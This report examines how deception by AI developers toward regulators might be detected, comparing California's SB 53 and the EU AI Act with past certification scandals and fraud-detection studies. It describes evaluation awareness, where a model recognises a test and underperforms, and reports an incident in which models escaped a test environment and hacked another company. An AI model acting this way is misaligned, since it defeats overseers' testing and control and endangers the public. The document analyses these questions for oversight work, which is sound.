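# Detecting deception by AI developers: lessons from product certification

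## What would it mean for an AI developer to deceive its overseers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models run their own safety tests and publish their own accounts of the results. Regulators, customers and the public depend on those accounts, which can be checked in very different ways. Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. An auditor comes by appointment, reads the test results the company provides, and judges whether they support the claim. An uninvited researcher spends a week on an ordinary paid account, trying to get the model to help with such a break-in. If the company withheld its worst test runs, even a careful auditor will probably not notice. The researcher may well find the problem, because his test does not depend on what the company provides. However, he cannot see the company's internal records,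 and if he finds no weakness, that proves rather little.

Makers of cars, medical implants and aircraft have deceived the bodies that certified their products, and their history is probably the most useful evidence on how such deception comes to light. Certification is a declaration, by a body other than the maker, that a product or company meets a stated standard. In the simplest arrangement, a government agency examines the product and issues the certificate itself. Agencies often lack the staff or expertise to do this, so many delegate. In the European Union, manufacturers pay private firms called notified bodies to assess the riskier medical devices. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make some of the findings on its behalf. These delegates exercise public authority while depending on the manufacturer for income and for most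 of what they know about the product.

Frontier AI has only a loose counterpart to this. The EU's AI Act provides for notified bodies and certificates in its chapter on high-risk systems, which is separate from the one on general-purpose models. California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, does not provide for certificates. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists that requirement among the provisions that lawmakers removed to meet opponents' objections. For now, many of an AI developer's overseers work from documents that the developer wrote.

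### Lies, omissions, ignorance and misbehaving models

Deception here means knowingly giving an overseer false, selective or incomplete evidence. It is hard to detect mainly because an overseer who receives a wrong answer usually cannot tell whether the person who gave it knew it was wrong.

A plain lie is the easiest case to describe. Suppose a developer's biologists find that a model gives usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen, but the company's system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that it publishes with the model, says they found no such thing. A real accusation of misleading the public came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, alleged that the company "misled and endangered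 the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) described the charge as one of deceptive safety claims. This is an allegation, not a finding, and it ties the misleading to conduct. It is presumably harder to prove that the company published a particular sentence knowing it was false.

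A developer can deceive its overseers by leaving out results, even if everything it reports is true. Suppose it tests a model for hacking ability in ten configurations and reports only the seven with low scores. Readers will underestimate the model's hacking ability, as the developer intended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint about an omission that is easier to see. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken the law, but this conceals much less than removing three results from a report that looks complete, because readers can tell that the assessments are missing.

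Some accusations of dishonesty are disputes about what a promise meant. Fortune (2026) reported in February on an earlier complaint by the Midas Project, which said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The framework calls for special protections against a model going rogue when cybersecurity risk is high, and the model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that the group had misread it, and pointed to a clarification in the safety report released with the model. The dispute could have arisen without anyone lying, because a loosely worded promise leaves the company that wrote it a lot of room to interpret it.

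A developer may also leave something out because it does not know about it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disclosure followed a review of unanticipated behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If the company learned of these contacts only through the review, any earlier statement that omitted them was mistaken rather than deceptive. To determine that, an overseer would need to know who inside the company had seen which logs, and when. A subpoena can obtain that kind of information, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has issued one to OpenAI.

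The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, shows how the same event can be read as evidence of either ignorance or knowledge. OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into the company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and wrote of dangerous actions that no human had directed. Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Both could be true, since people at the company may have known that the environment was weak even if nobody directed the attack. To charge the company with deception and not just recklessness, the state would also need to show that it knew of the weakness while giving the public a different impression.

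A developer that avoids a test because it fears the result is a borderline case. It seems fairest to call this deception only if the developer then presents the untested question as settled. A developer that writes "we did not test for this" may be irresponsible, but it has told its overseer the truth.

The last possibility, which is specific to AI, is that a model recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. For example, a model might notice the standard phrasing of a safety test and fail a task that it would complete for a paying user. The developer would then report the low score in good faith, but the overseer would still be misled. This differs from a car with software that cuts emissions only on the test stand, because an engineer wrote the software to do that. SB 53 treats the model's conduct separately from the developer's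 statements. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state, one of which is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls.

That can change if the engineers later read the model's reasoning and find remarks about being in a test, but the company still publishes the score without mentioning them. The problem began with the model's misbehaviour, but it now includes an omission by the company. So what people at the company knew when they made a statement about an event matters more than what kind of event it was.

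### Five routes for evidence

A detection channel is a route by which evidence of deception reaches someone able to act on it. The four channels that matter most here are reports by insiders, independent replication (outsiders repeat a developer's test, or test the same claim in their own way), incident reporting, and monitoring of a model once it is in use. The thing to compare them with is the developer-arranged audit, an outside assessment in which the company controls the timing, the scope, the evidence or the payment. They differ mainly in who controls what:

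| Route | Who chooses the moment | Who supplies the evidence | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider report | The employee | The employee, from internal records or memory | Mostly the recipient; in California, anonymised summaries go to the legislature from 2027 |
| Independent replication | The tester, given access | The tester's own experiments | The tester, unless the terms of access forbid it |
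| Incident reporting | Whoever discovers the event | Mostly the developer; in California the public may report too | The agency; in California, anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| Monitoring after release | Nobody in particular, since it is continuous | Users and researchers, though the developer holds the fullest logs | Whoever collected the data |
| Developer-arranged audit | Usually the developer | Mostly the developer | The developer, or the auditor on agreed terms |

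The labels in the table matter less than the cells. An incident report that the developer writes about itself has much in common with an audit, and a replication that depends on special access from the developer can become more like one. An audit can also become quite independent if someone other than the developer sets its terms. For example, when the European Commission evaluates a general-purpose model itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it set the time limit and specify the access, which can include the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training). The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what its testers do. The company still knows that an evaluation is coming, but it does not decide what the testers look at.

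The channels also differ in what they can establish about knowledge. An outside test can show that a published claim is wrong, but the result will be the same whether the company lied, made a mistake or was itself misled by its model. An insider with a memo can show that somebody knew. But insiders can't report a danger that nobody at the company has noticed, while users may discover it within days of release. A case for deception will therefore tend to need evidence both that the statement was false and that the people behind it knew.

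### The duties that make a false statement unlawful

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, have heavier duties. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

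The part that relies on trust consists of two documents. Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and handle the risks of using their models internally. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model. Smaller developers' reports need only cover matters such as release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A system card can serve as the report.

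As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but does not prescribe a particular level of care. A developer that promises little in its framework therefore has less to misreport.

Besides requiring these documents, the law prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about its management of that risk. A large developer also may not mislead about whether it follows its own framework. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it seems to cover an executive's interview or a blog post. This gives cautious companies a reason to say less in public, even though the law is meant to increase transparency.

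There is an exception for a statement "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both halves have to hold. A company that sincerely believed its model was safe, on the strength of a test that no competent engineer would have relied on, fails the second half. The statute is in this respect wider than the definition of deception above, since it can catch carelessness. In other respects it is narrower:

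- "Catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. A lie about how often a model gives bad medical advice would probably fall outside it.
- The ban covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalty reaches only large ones.
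- Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Omission is the harder question under SB 53. A large developer that leaves out a required summary violates the law by failing to publish a compliant document. If it leaves out three bad test runs, the state would have to argue that reporting only the other seven made the report materially misleading. That argument seems sound, though the statute does not define "materially". Other laws may cover some omissions that SB 53 does not. The Los Angeles Times described the claim against OpenAI as resting on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, which is not specific to AI.

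The European duties focus more on informing regulators than on informing the public. Under *Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They are exempt from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. The public receives a summary of the training content. The open-source exemption does not apply to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". For these, *Article 55* also requires providers to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the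 model secure. A provider that never looked for a danger therefore has a weaker excuse for not knowing about it than under the Californian approach, because it had a duty to look.

The rule against false answers is correspondingly broad. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows fines for a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The word "incomplete" covers the seven-out-of-ten case, whatever impression the rest of the document gave. Lawyers may answer a request for information on a company's behalf, but *Article 91* leaves the company fully responsible for what they send. If the Commission closes a case based on misleading information, its implementing regulation allows it to reopen the case.

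The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two limits apply for now. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to keep formal requests in reserve. The Act clearly allows fines for misleading answers to formal requests. Its wording is less clear on whether the fines also cover misleading answers in these dialogues, where providers may give many of their early answers.

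## Who discovered that product certifiers had been deceived?

Fines for misleading a regulator only matter once somebody discovers the deception. In the best-known cases, routine certification work did not uncover it. Outside researchers caught Volkswagen, surgeons and a tip-off exposed a French maker of breast implants, and an insider exposed the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu. What Boeing had kept from the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX came out only after two crashes. The first sign of deception usually proved little by itself, so somebody with the power to demand answers or enter the premises had to complete the investigation.

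### Volkswagen

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission limits. The EPA cannot certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens the emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen's defeat device was software that detected when a car was being tested. It did so from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, according to the EPA's violation notice, which Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quoted. The software turned the emission controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, so the certifier's measurements were real but did not reflect normal driving. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road, and its list of affected models goes back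 to the 2009 model year.

The EPA had checks on cars already in use. Manufacturers tested some of these cars and reported the results, and the agency tested a few dozen a year at its own laboratory in Michigan. Neither programme showed a problem with the Volkswagens, presumably because the software detected these tests too.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem while testing cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, and planned to use diesels sold in America as evidence. A timeline by the university's emissions research centre, CAFEE (2019), shows that the ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012. Between March and May 2013, the researchers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They measured emissions in the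 laboratory and on the road, driving more than 1,500 miles per vehicle in California. The Volkswagens emitted far more on the road than the researchers had expected.

This did not prove that anyone had cheated. A car can pollute more on the road because of a faulty part or poor calibration, so Volkswagen could treat the problem as a fault to repair. The researchers delivered their final report in May 2014, and in December the company announced a voluntary recall. The EPA and its Californian counterpart, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), kept investigating. Work Truck, a trade publication, reported that Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices after the two agencies demanded an explanation. According to CAFEE's timeline, the company's engineers admitted this to CARB on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the researchers' report.

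Both agencies credited the researchers. In CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, they said they had uncovered the software after the university's independent analysis raised questions about emissions. The case eventually involved 11 million cars worldwide, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. It is one of the strongest arguments for independent replication, but the discovery also depended on luck. If the ICCT had chosen three other diesels, or had settled for laboratory results, the software might have gone unnoticed for years more.

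### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants. European law treated these as high-risk devices, so PIP needed certificates from a notified body. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. PIP stated in its design file that the implants contained a medical-grade gel from a supplier called NuSil. But the French regulator, Afssaps, announced in *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prothese (PIP)* (2010) that most implants made since 2001 contained a different gel. PIP mixed it from silicone oils that its suppliers did not intend for medical use.

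TÜV visited PIP regularly, on dates PIP knew in advance. The fullest record is Afssaps' *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), a review the health minister ordered after the scandal. It lists eight audits between December 2001 and January 2010, each lasting one to four days, and PIP passed them all. The last ended seven weeks before government inspectors found the fraud. According to Clinica's *TÜV "thoroughly deceived" by PIP over breast implant CE mark*, TÜV's explanation was that PIP had fooled its testers.

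The government did little better for most of this time. Afssaps inspected the factory in June 2001 and found that PIP had mixed the two components of one batch of gel at 2.7 to 1 instead of the supplier's specified 3 to 1. PIP suggested that this was a weighing error, withdrew the batch and promised better quality control, and the agency recorded all the problems as resolved. Two months after the inspection, the Australian regulator complained about the poor quality of PIP's answers and suspected a problem with its quality system. Afssaps did not inspect PIP again until 2010.

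Surgeons kept finding that PIP's silicone implants had ruptured early. Health professionals sent Afssaps 8 reports of problems with the implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. A surgeon in Marseille reported a rupture after only eight months, asked the manufacturer to explain, and in October 2009 sent the agency a registered letter about it. The agency replied in March 2010, after he sent a reminder.

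The statistics gave Afssaps less clear evidence of a problem than the surgeons' letters did. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported ruptures in about 0.11% of the PIP implants sold, a slightly lower rate than for one of PIP's competitors. Including PIP's own reports raised the figure to 0.61%. Afssaps discounted these because most other manufacturers reported few or no ruptures, and it assumed that PIP was simply reporting more of its ruptures than they did. Many of the ruptures that doctors reported after the scandal broke had happened in 2008 and 2009. Complete reports at the time might well have made the pattern obvious.

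A tip-off led the agency to the gel itself. In November 2009, an expert on the national committee for device safety forwarded an accusation against PIP, with photographs of containers that did not hold NuSil's material. The agency's inspectors did not get a request to visit until 1 March 2010, and they gave PIP five days' notice because they did not suspect fraud. The day before the visit, somebody sent the inspector a photograph of containers of industrial silicone. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors found six discarded containers of it at the factory. More than 400,000 women are thought to have received PIP implants, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013).

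Afssaps later doubted that an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. This conclusion was convenient for the agency, which was judging its own record, but the sequence of events gives it some support. PIP knew about the March 2010 visit in advance, just as it had known about TÜV's, but this time the inspector seems to have succeeded by knowing what to look for. This suggests that a specific lead can be more useful than surprise, though surprise can still help because a company with no notice has no time to hide containers.

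### Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, cheated on tests that supported its applications for certification. An insider's report in 2023 led the company to admit irregularities in side-collision testing. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), Daihatsu admitted the first irregularity, involving door linings, in April and another in May.

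Daihatsu then appointed an outside committee to investigate. The Sun Daily reported that the committee's chair was a former president of the Tokyo District Court and another member had run the engineering and safety department of the transport ministry's road bureau. In December the committee reported irregularities in 174 further items across 25 test categories, affecting 64 vehicle models and three engines. The irregularities included falsified test results, according to Fortune (2023). The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common from 2014. Daihatsu halted shipments of all the models it was producing.

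Investigations arranged by a company can be useful. Daihatsu chose the committee's members and gave them their mandate, yet they found far more cheating than the company had admitted in the spring. However, they started work after Daihatsu had confessed to some of it, when a clean report would have convinced few people. A certifier doing a routine check has no such confession to start from, and the company has good reason to hope that it finds nothing.

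### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. In late 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of an important change to MCAS. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* explains that the change affected the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. The pilots did not tell the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need, so that group was working from an outdated description of the software.

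The first public sign of trouble was the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that on the same aircraft's previous flight, the day before, a bad sensor reading had set off MCAS and pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut the power to that part of the controls. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the step that had saved the flight, so the next crew did not know about it. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

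The House committee opened its investigation within days of the second crash. Over eighteen months it gathered roughly 600,000 pages of documents, many from Boeing and the FAA, and held two dozen formal interviews. Whistleblowers also contacted it. According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, internal messages showed that employees had raised concerns about MCAS and its dependence on one sensor, and that Boeing had dismissed them. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, highlighted the committee's finding that Boeing had concealed a test in which its pilot judged the result "catastrophic".

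People inside Boeing had worried about MCAS before the crashes, but the public did not learn of their warnings until Congress requested the records afterward. People disagree about whether to call this deception or regulatory capture. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group, while the House committee's Democratic staff also blamed the FAA for growing too close to the company.

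### Who noticed, and who could prove it

| Case | What the certifier saw | First signal | Who acted on it | How long the deception lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Test results from cars that had recognised the test | University researchers' measurements on the road | EPA and CARB | About seven years, from the 2009 model year to 2015 |
| PIP | A design file naming the wrong gel, and a factory that passed every audit | Surgeons' reports of ruptures, then a tip-off | Afssaps | About nine years, from 2001 to 2010 |
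| Daihatsu | Improper or falsified test results | An insider's report | The company, then its outside committee | Up to 34 years, from 1989 to 2023, though not continuously for every model |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A description of MCAS that omitted an important change | The Lion Air crash | Accident investigators, Congress and prosecutors | About two years, from late 2016 to the first crash |

In all four cases the certifier depended on evidence that the company had produced, or on a test whose conditions the company knew. The people who noticed something wrong had other evidence, such as a car's emissions on Californian roads or a ruptured implant found during surgery. Except for the insider at Daihatsu, they mostly could not tell whether the company knew about the problem. The university researchers could not make Volkswagen's engineers answer questions, and the surgeons could not inspect PIP's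 factory.

Some certifiers were useful once they had a lead. The software had fooled the EPA's routine tests, but the EPA was one of the two agencies that later got the admission, partly because it had authority over the manufacturer.

### How often does each route work?

Four scandals are too few to show how common each route is. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) tried to measure this for large financial frauds at American companies. They began with 2,171 lawsuits brought on behalf of groups of shareholders (class actions) over alleged frauds that ended between 1996 and 2004. They reasoned that a fraud serious enough to hurt a company's share price would almost always attract such a suit.

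Many of these suits were weak, so the researchers removed most of them. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. Then they dropped suits that were dismissed by judges, settled for less than $3 million, or concerned unusual types of misconduct. After reading the remaining cases and removing a few more, they had 230, including Enron and WorldCom. Most companies had settled without admitting anything, so these are alleged frauds, and some may have been gross negligence.

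For each case, Dyck and colleagues searched news articles, about 800 on average, to find who had prompted the discovery. Their answer can differ from the well-known account. The press called Enron employee Sherron Watkins the whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had questioned the company's accounting eight months earlier.

In 32% of the cases, the discovery was traced to the company itself, often after a business setback or a change of management. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the remaining 68%, and the shares below are percentages of those cases.

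| Who revealed the fraud | Share of these cases | Median time since the fraud began |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 20.9 months |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 16% | 13.3 months |
| Auditors | 14% | 14.7 months |
| Financial analysts | 14% | 9.1 months, together with short sellers |
| News media | 14% | 21.0 months |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 6% | 9.1 months, together with analysts |
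| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% | 21.2 months |

Employees top the table, but not by much, and their 19% is only about 13% of the whole sample. Auditors, who examine the accounts of every listed company, were first in only about one case in seven. The table doesn't show that any particular employee is more likely to speak up than an auditor, because a big company has thousands of employees and usually one auditing firm.

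Employees revealed frauds that had been running for longer than those others revealed. Employees may have hesitated to report them, or analysts and auditors may have already caught the easier ones. The study also capped the length of every fraud at three years, to allow for a change in the legal time limit for suits, so its medians can't be compared with PIP's nine years.

Money seems to encourage employees to reveal fraud. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are especially likely in healthcare. Employees revealed 46.7% of the frauds in that industry and 16.3% elsewhere. Exposing fraud also carries considerable risks. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly, which makes it less surprising that so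 many others stayed anonymous.

The study found that official monitors revealed a larger share of frauds after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act, which followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, increased auditors' duties and the penalties for failing in them. Auditors, the SEC and industry regulators together revealed 27% of the cases before the act, according to the body of the paper (its abstract gives 35%), and 54% afterwards. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary of the paper, cautioned that the improvement might be temporary, because auditors were under enormous public scrutiny. Still, the increase is evidence that audits can catch more when auditors face real consequences for missing fraud.

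All these percentages come from the 2007 working paper. The abstract of the revised version, published under the same title in the *Journal of Finance* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), no longer gave percentages. Its broad conclusion was similar, that detection "takes a village", including employees, the media and industry regulators. It was more specific about motives, finding that reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists in large cases, and that money helped to explain why employees came forward. The 19% figure for employees is therefore best attributed to the working paper.

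The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, regularly surveys its members about occupational fraud, which people commit against their own employers. Tips have long been the most common way of discovering it, well ahead of outside audits, and many come from employees. That fits the other evidence, but the situation is quite different from Volkswagen's. An employer wants to hear that someone is stealing from it, but may not want to hear that a test result its sales depend on is false.

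### What the counts leave out

These studies count only deceptions that somebody discovered. The same three economists later tried to estimate how much fraud such studies miss. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which put its former clients under unusual scrutiny, and concluded that most corporate fraud normally goes undetected. If so, the shares in the table describe only the minority of cases that were discovered, and the hidden ones could look quite different.

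The method also misses deceptions that somebody caught early. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that a board or an internal audit committee might stop a fraud before the public hears of it. A notified body that refuses a certificate because the paperwork looks odd will also seldom make the news. The four product cases are worse in this respect than the economists' sample, because they are famous for the certifiers' failures. They can show how a certifier gets deceived, but they are no basis for estimating how often it happens.

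These sources also don't show what audits deter. If the prospect of a visit from TÜV had kept ten other manufacturers honest, there would be no scandals for these sources to report. The inspections that followed the PIP scandal offer a small hint. Afssaps inspected the other companies that made or distributed silicone breast implants in France, and sent samples of their materials to its laboratories. It found problems with documentation, manufacturing and quality control, and one maker had not told its notified body about major changes. But after the companies promised corrections, the agency let the implants stay on the market. So the system that failed badly with PIP may have worked tolerably well for its competitors, or perhaps they were more honest.

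Finally, financial fraud differs from deception in product testing. Shareholders, analysts and short sellers study a listed company's accounts because they have money at stake, and the accounts follow detailed rules. Few people have a similar reason to study the gel in an implant. On the other hand, anyone can examine a product once it is on the market, unlike a company's ledger.

### How far does the comparison carry over to AI?

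The biggest weakness in the comparison is probably that AI lacks settled standards. Volkswagen had to meet a numerical limit, PIP had named a particular gel, and Daihatsu had to run prescribed crash tests. Once someone made the right measurement, they could fairly easily show that the product did not match its certificate. There is no agreed limit on how much an AI model may help with a cyberattack. A large developer in California writes its own safety framework, and an outsider who wants to prove that it made a false claim must first establish what the claim meant. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over one sentence in OpenAI's framework shows how hard that can be.

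Models also change after testing. A developer may retrain a model, adjust its instructions or add a filter, often for good reasons. If a researcher then gets a different result from the one in the system card, the company can reply that the model has since been updated, which may be true. The same problem arises outside AI. PIP's products differed from those described in its file, and Boeing changed MCAS during development without the relevant FAA group learning of it. However, European law required PIP to tell its notified body about any change to the product, including the raw materials. Outside testers of AI models need something comparable, at least a reliable record of which version was running on which day.

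At each of the four companies, somebody knew something that the certifier did not, so a tip-off, an internal message or an admission could settle the matter. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know that its model did well only because it recognised the test, in which case nobody at the company could reveal this. The West Virginia method, testing the product under ordinary conditions and comparing the results with the official ones, could still work.

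AI may also produce fewer visible warnings. Women with ruptured implants see surgeons, and plane crashes make the news, but someone who uses a model for help with a weapon will not report it. For the worst risks, waiting for the first accident would be even less acceptable than it was with the 737 MAX.

In some ways, though, AI should be easier to check than an implant. PIP kept such poor records that Afssaps could not tell which gel a given implant contained without analysing it. Users of the same version of an AI model usually have identical copies, so one researcher's finding can apply to millions of users. Repeating a test hundreds of times also costs little. A dishonest developer could give a known evaluator a better-behaved model than the one it sells, but this would be much harder if the evaluator used an ordinary customer's account.

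The comparison holds up best on incentives and control over evidence. PIP could choose its certifier from all the notified bodies in Europe. TÜV's audit reports went to PIP, and the annual ones never reached Afssaps. AI developers likewise supply most of the evidence about their models, often choose who assesses them, and gain customers and investment from a favourable result. These conditions don't depend on a settled standard or on whether the product is a car or a computer program. They make routine audits vulnerable to deception even when the auditors are competent, and experiments on auditors' incentives suggest that who chooses and pays auditors also affects what they report.

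## Why do audits arranged by the audited company miss deception?

An auditor can be honest, follow every step of the procedure and still approve a false claim. The audited company often chooses and pays the auditor, knows the date of the visit, and picks the samples and records that the auditor sees. The procedure mostly covers how the auditor handles evidence, so it offers little protection when the company has already shaped that evidence.

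### Choosing and paying the auditor

Every audit procedure leaves some decisions to the auditor, such as whether to blame an odd reading on a faulty sensor or spend another day investigating it. Suppose ten honest firms offer audits, and two of them tend to give their clients the benefit of the doubt. A company with something to hide will hire one of the two. No bribery is needed, and the lenient firms may sincerely think their approach is reasonable. The stricter firms will lose business, which gives them a reason to become more lenient.

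Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat went beyond leniency. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions in three seasons and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

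Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a reformed audit and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
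- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

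Near the end, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, presumably because these looked compliant without attracting attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

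| Source of the readings | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

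Pollution also fell, though less dramatically. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. More truthful audits seem to have mainly changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear punishment.

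Because every reformed plant got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Auditors in the reformed group reported noticeably more pollution as soon as their pay began to depend on accuracy, which hints that the pay change mattered. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else may have caused the jump. They also warned that the benefits might shrink over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

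Many of Gujarat's ordinary auditors seem to have invented readings, so better incentives could improve their audits a lot. The same reform would probably help less where auditors already work carefully but depend on the company for their evidence.

### Choosing the date

Plants in both Gujarat groups knew their audit dates in advance. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its pollution-control equipment, or turn down its boilers, on the day the auditor came. Even an auditor who measured accurately would then report less pollution than the plant usually emitted.

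Drug factories have also had time to prepare for inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines for the American market, many of them abroad. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FDA almost always inspected domestic factories unannounced but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. A factory can use that time to hide its problems or to fix them, which is good for patients if the repairs last.

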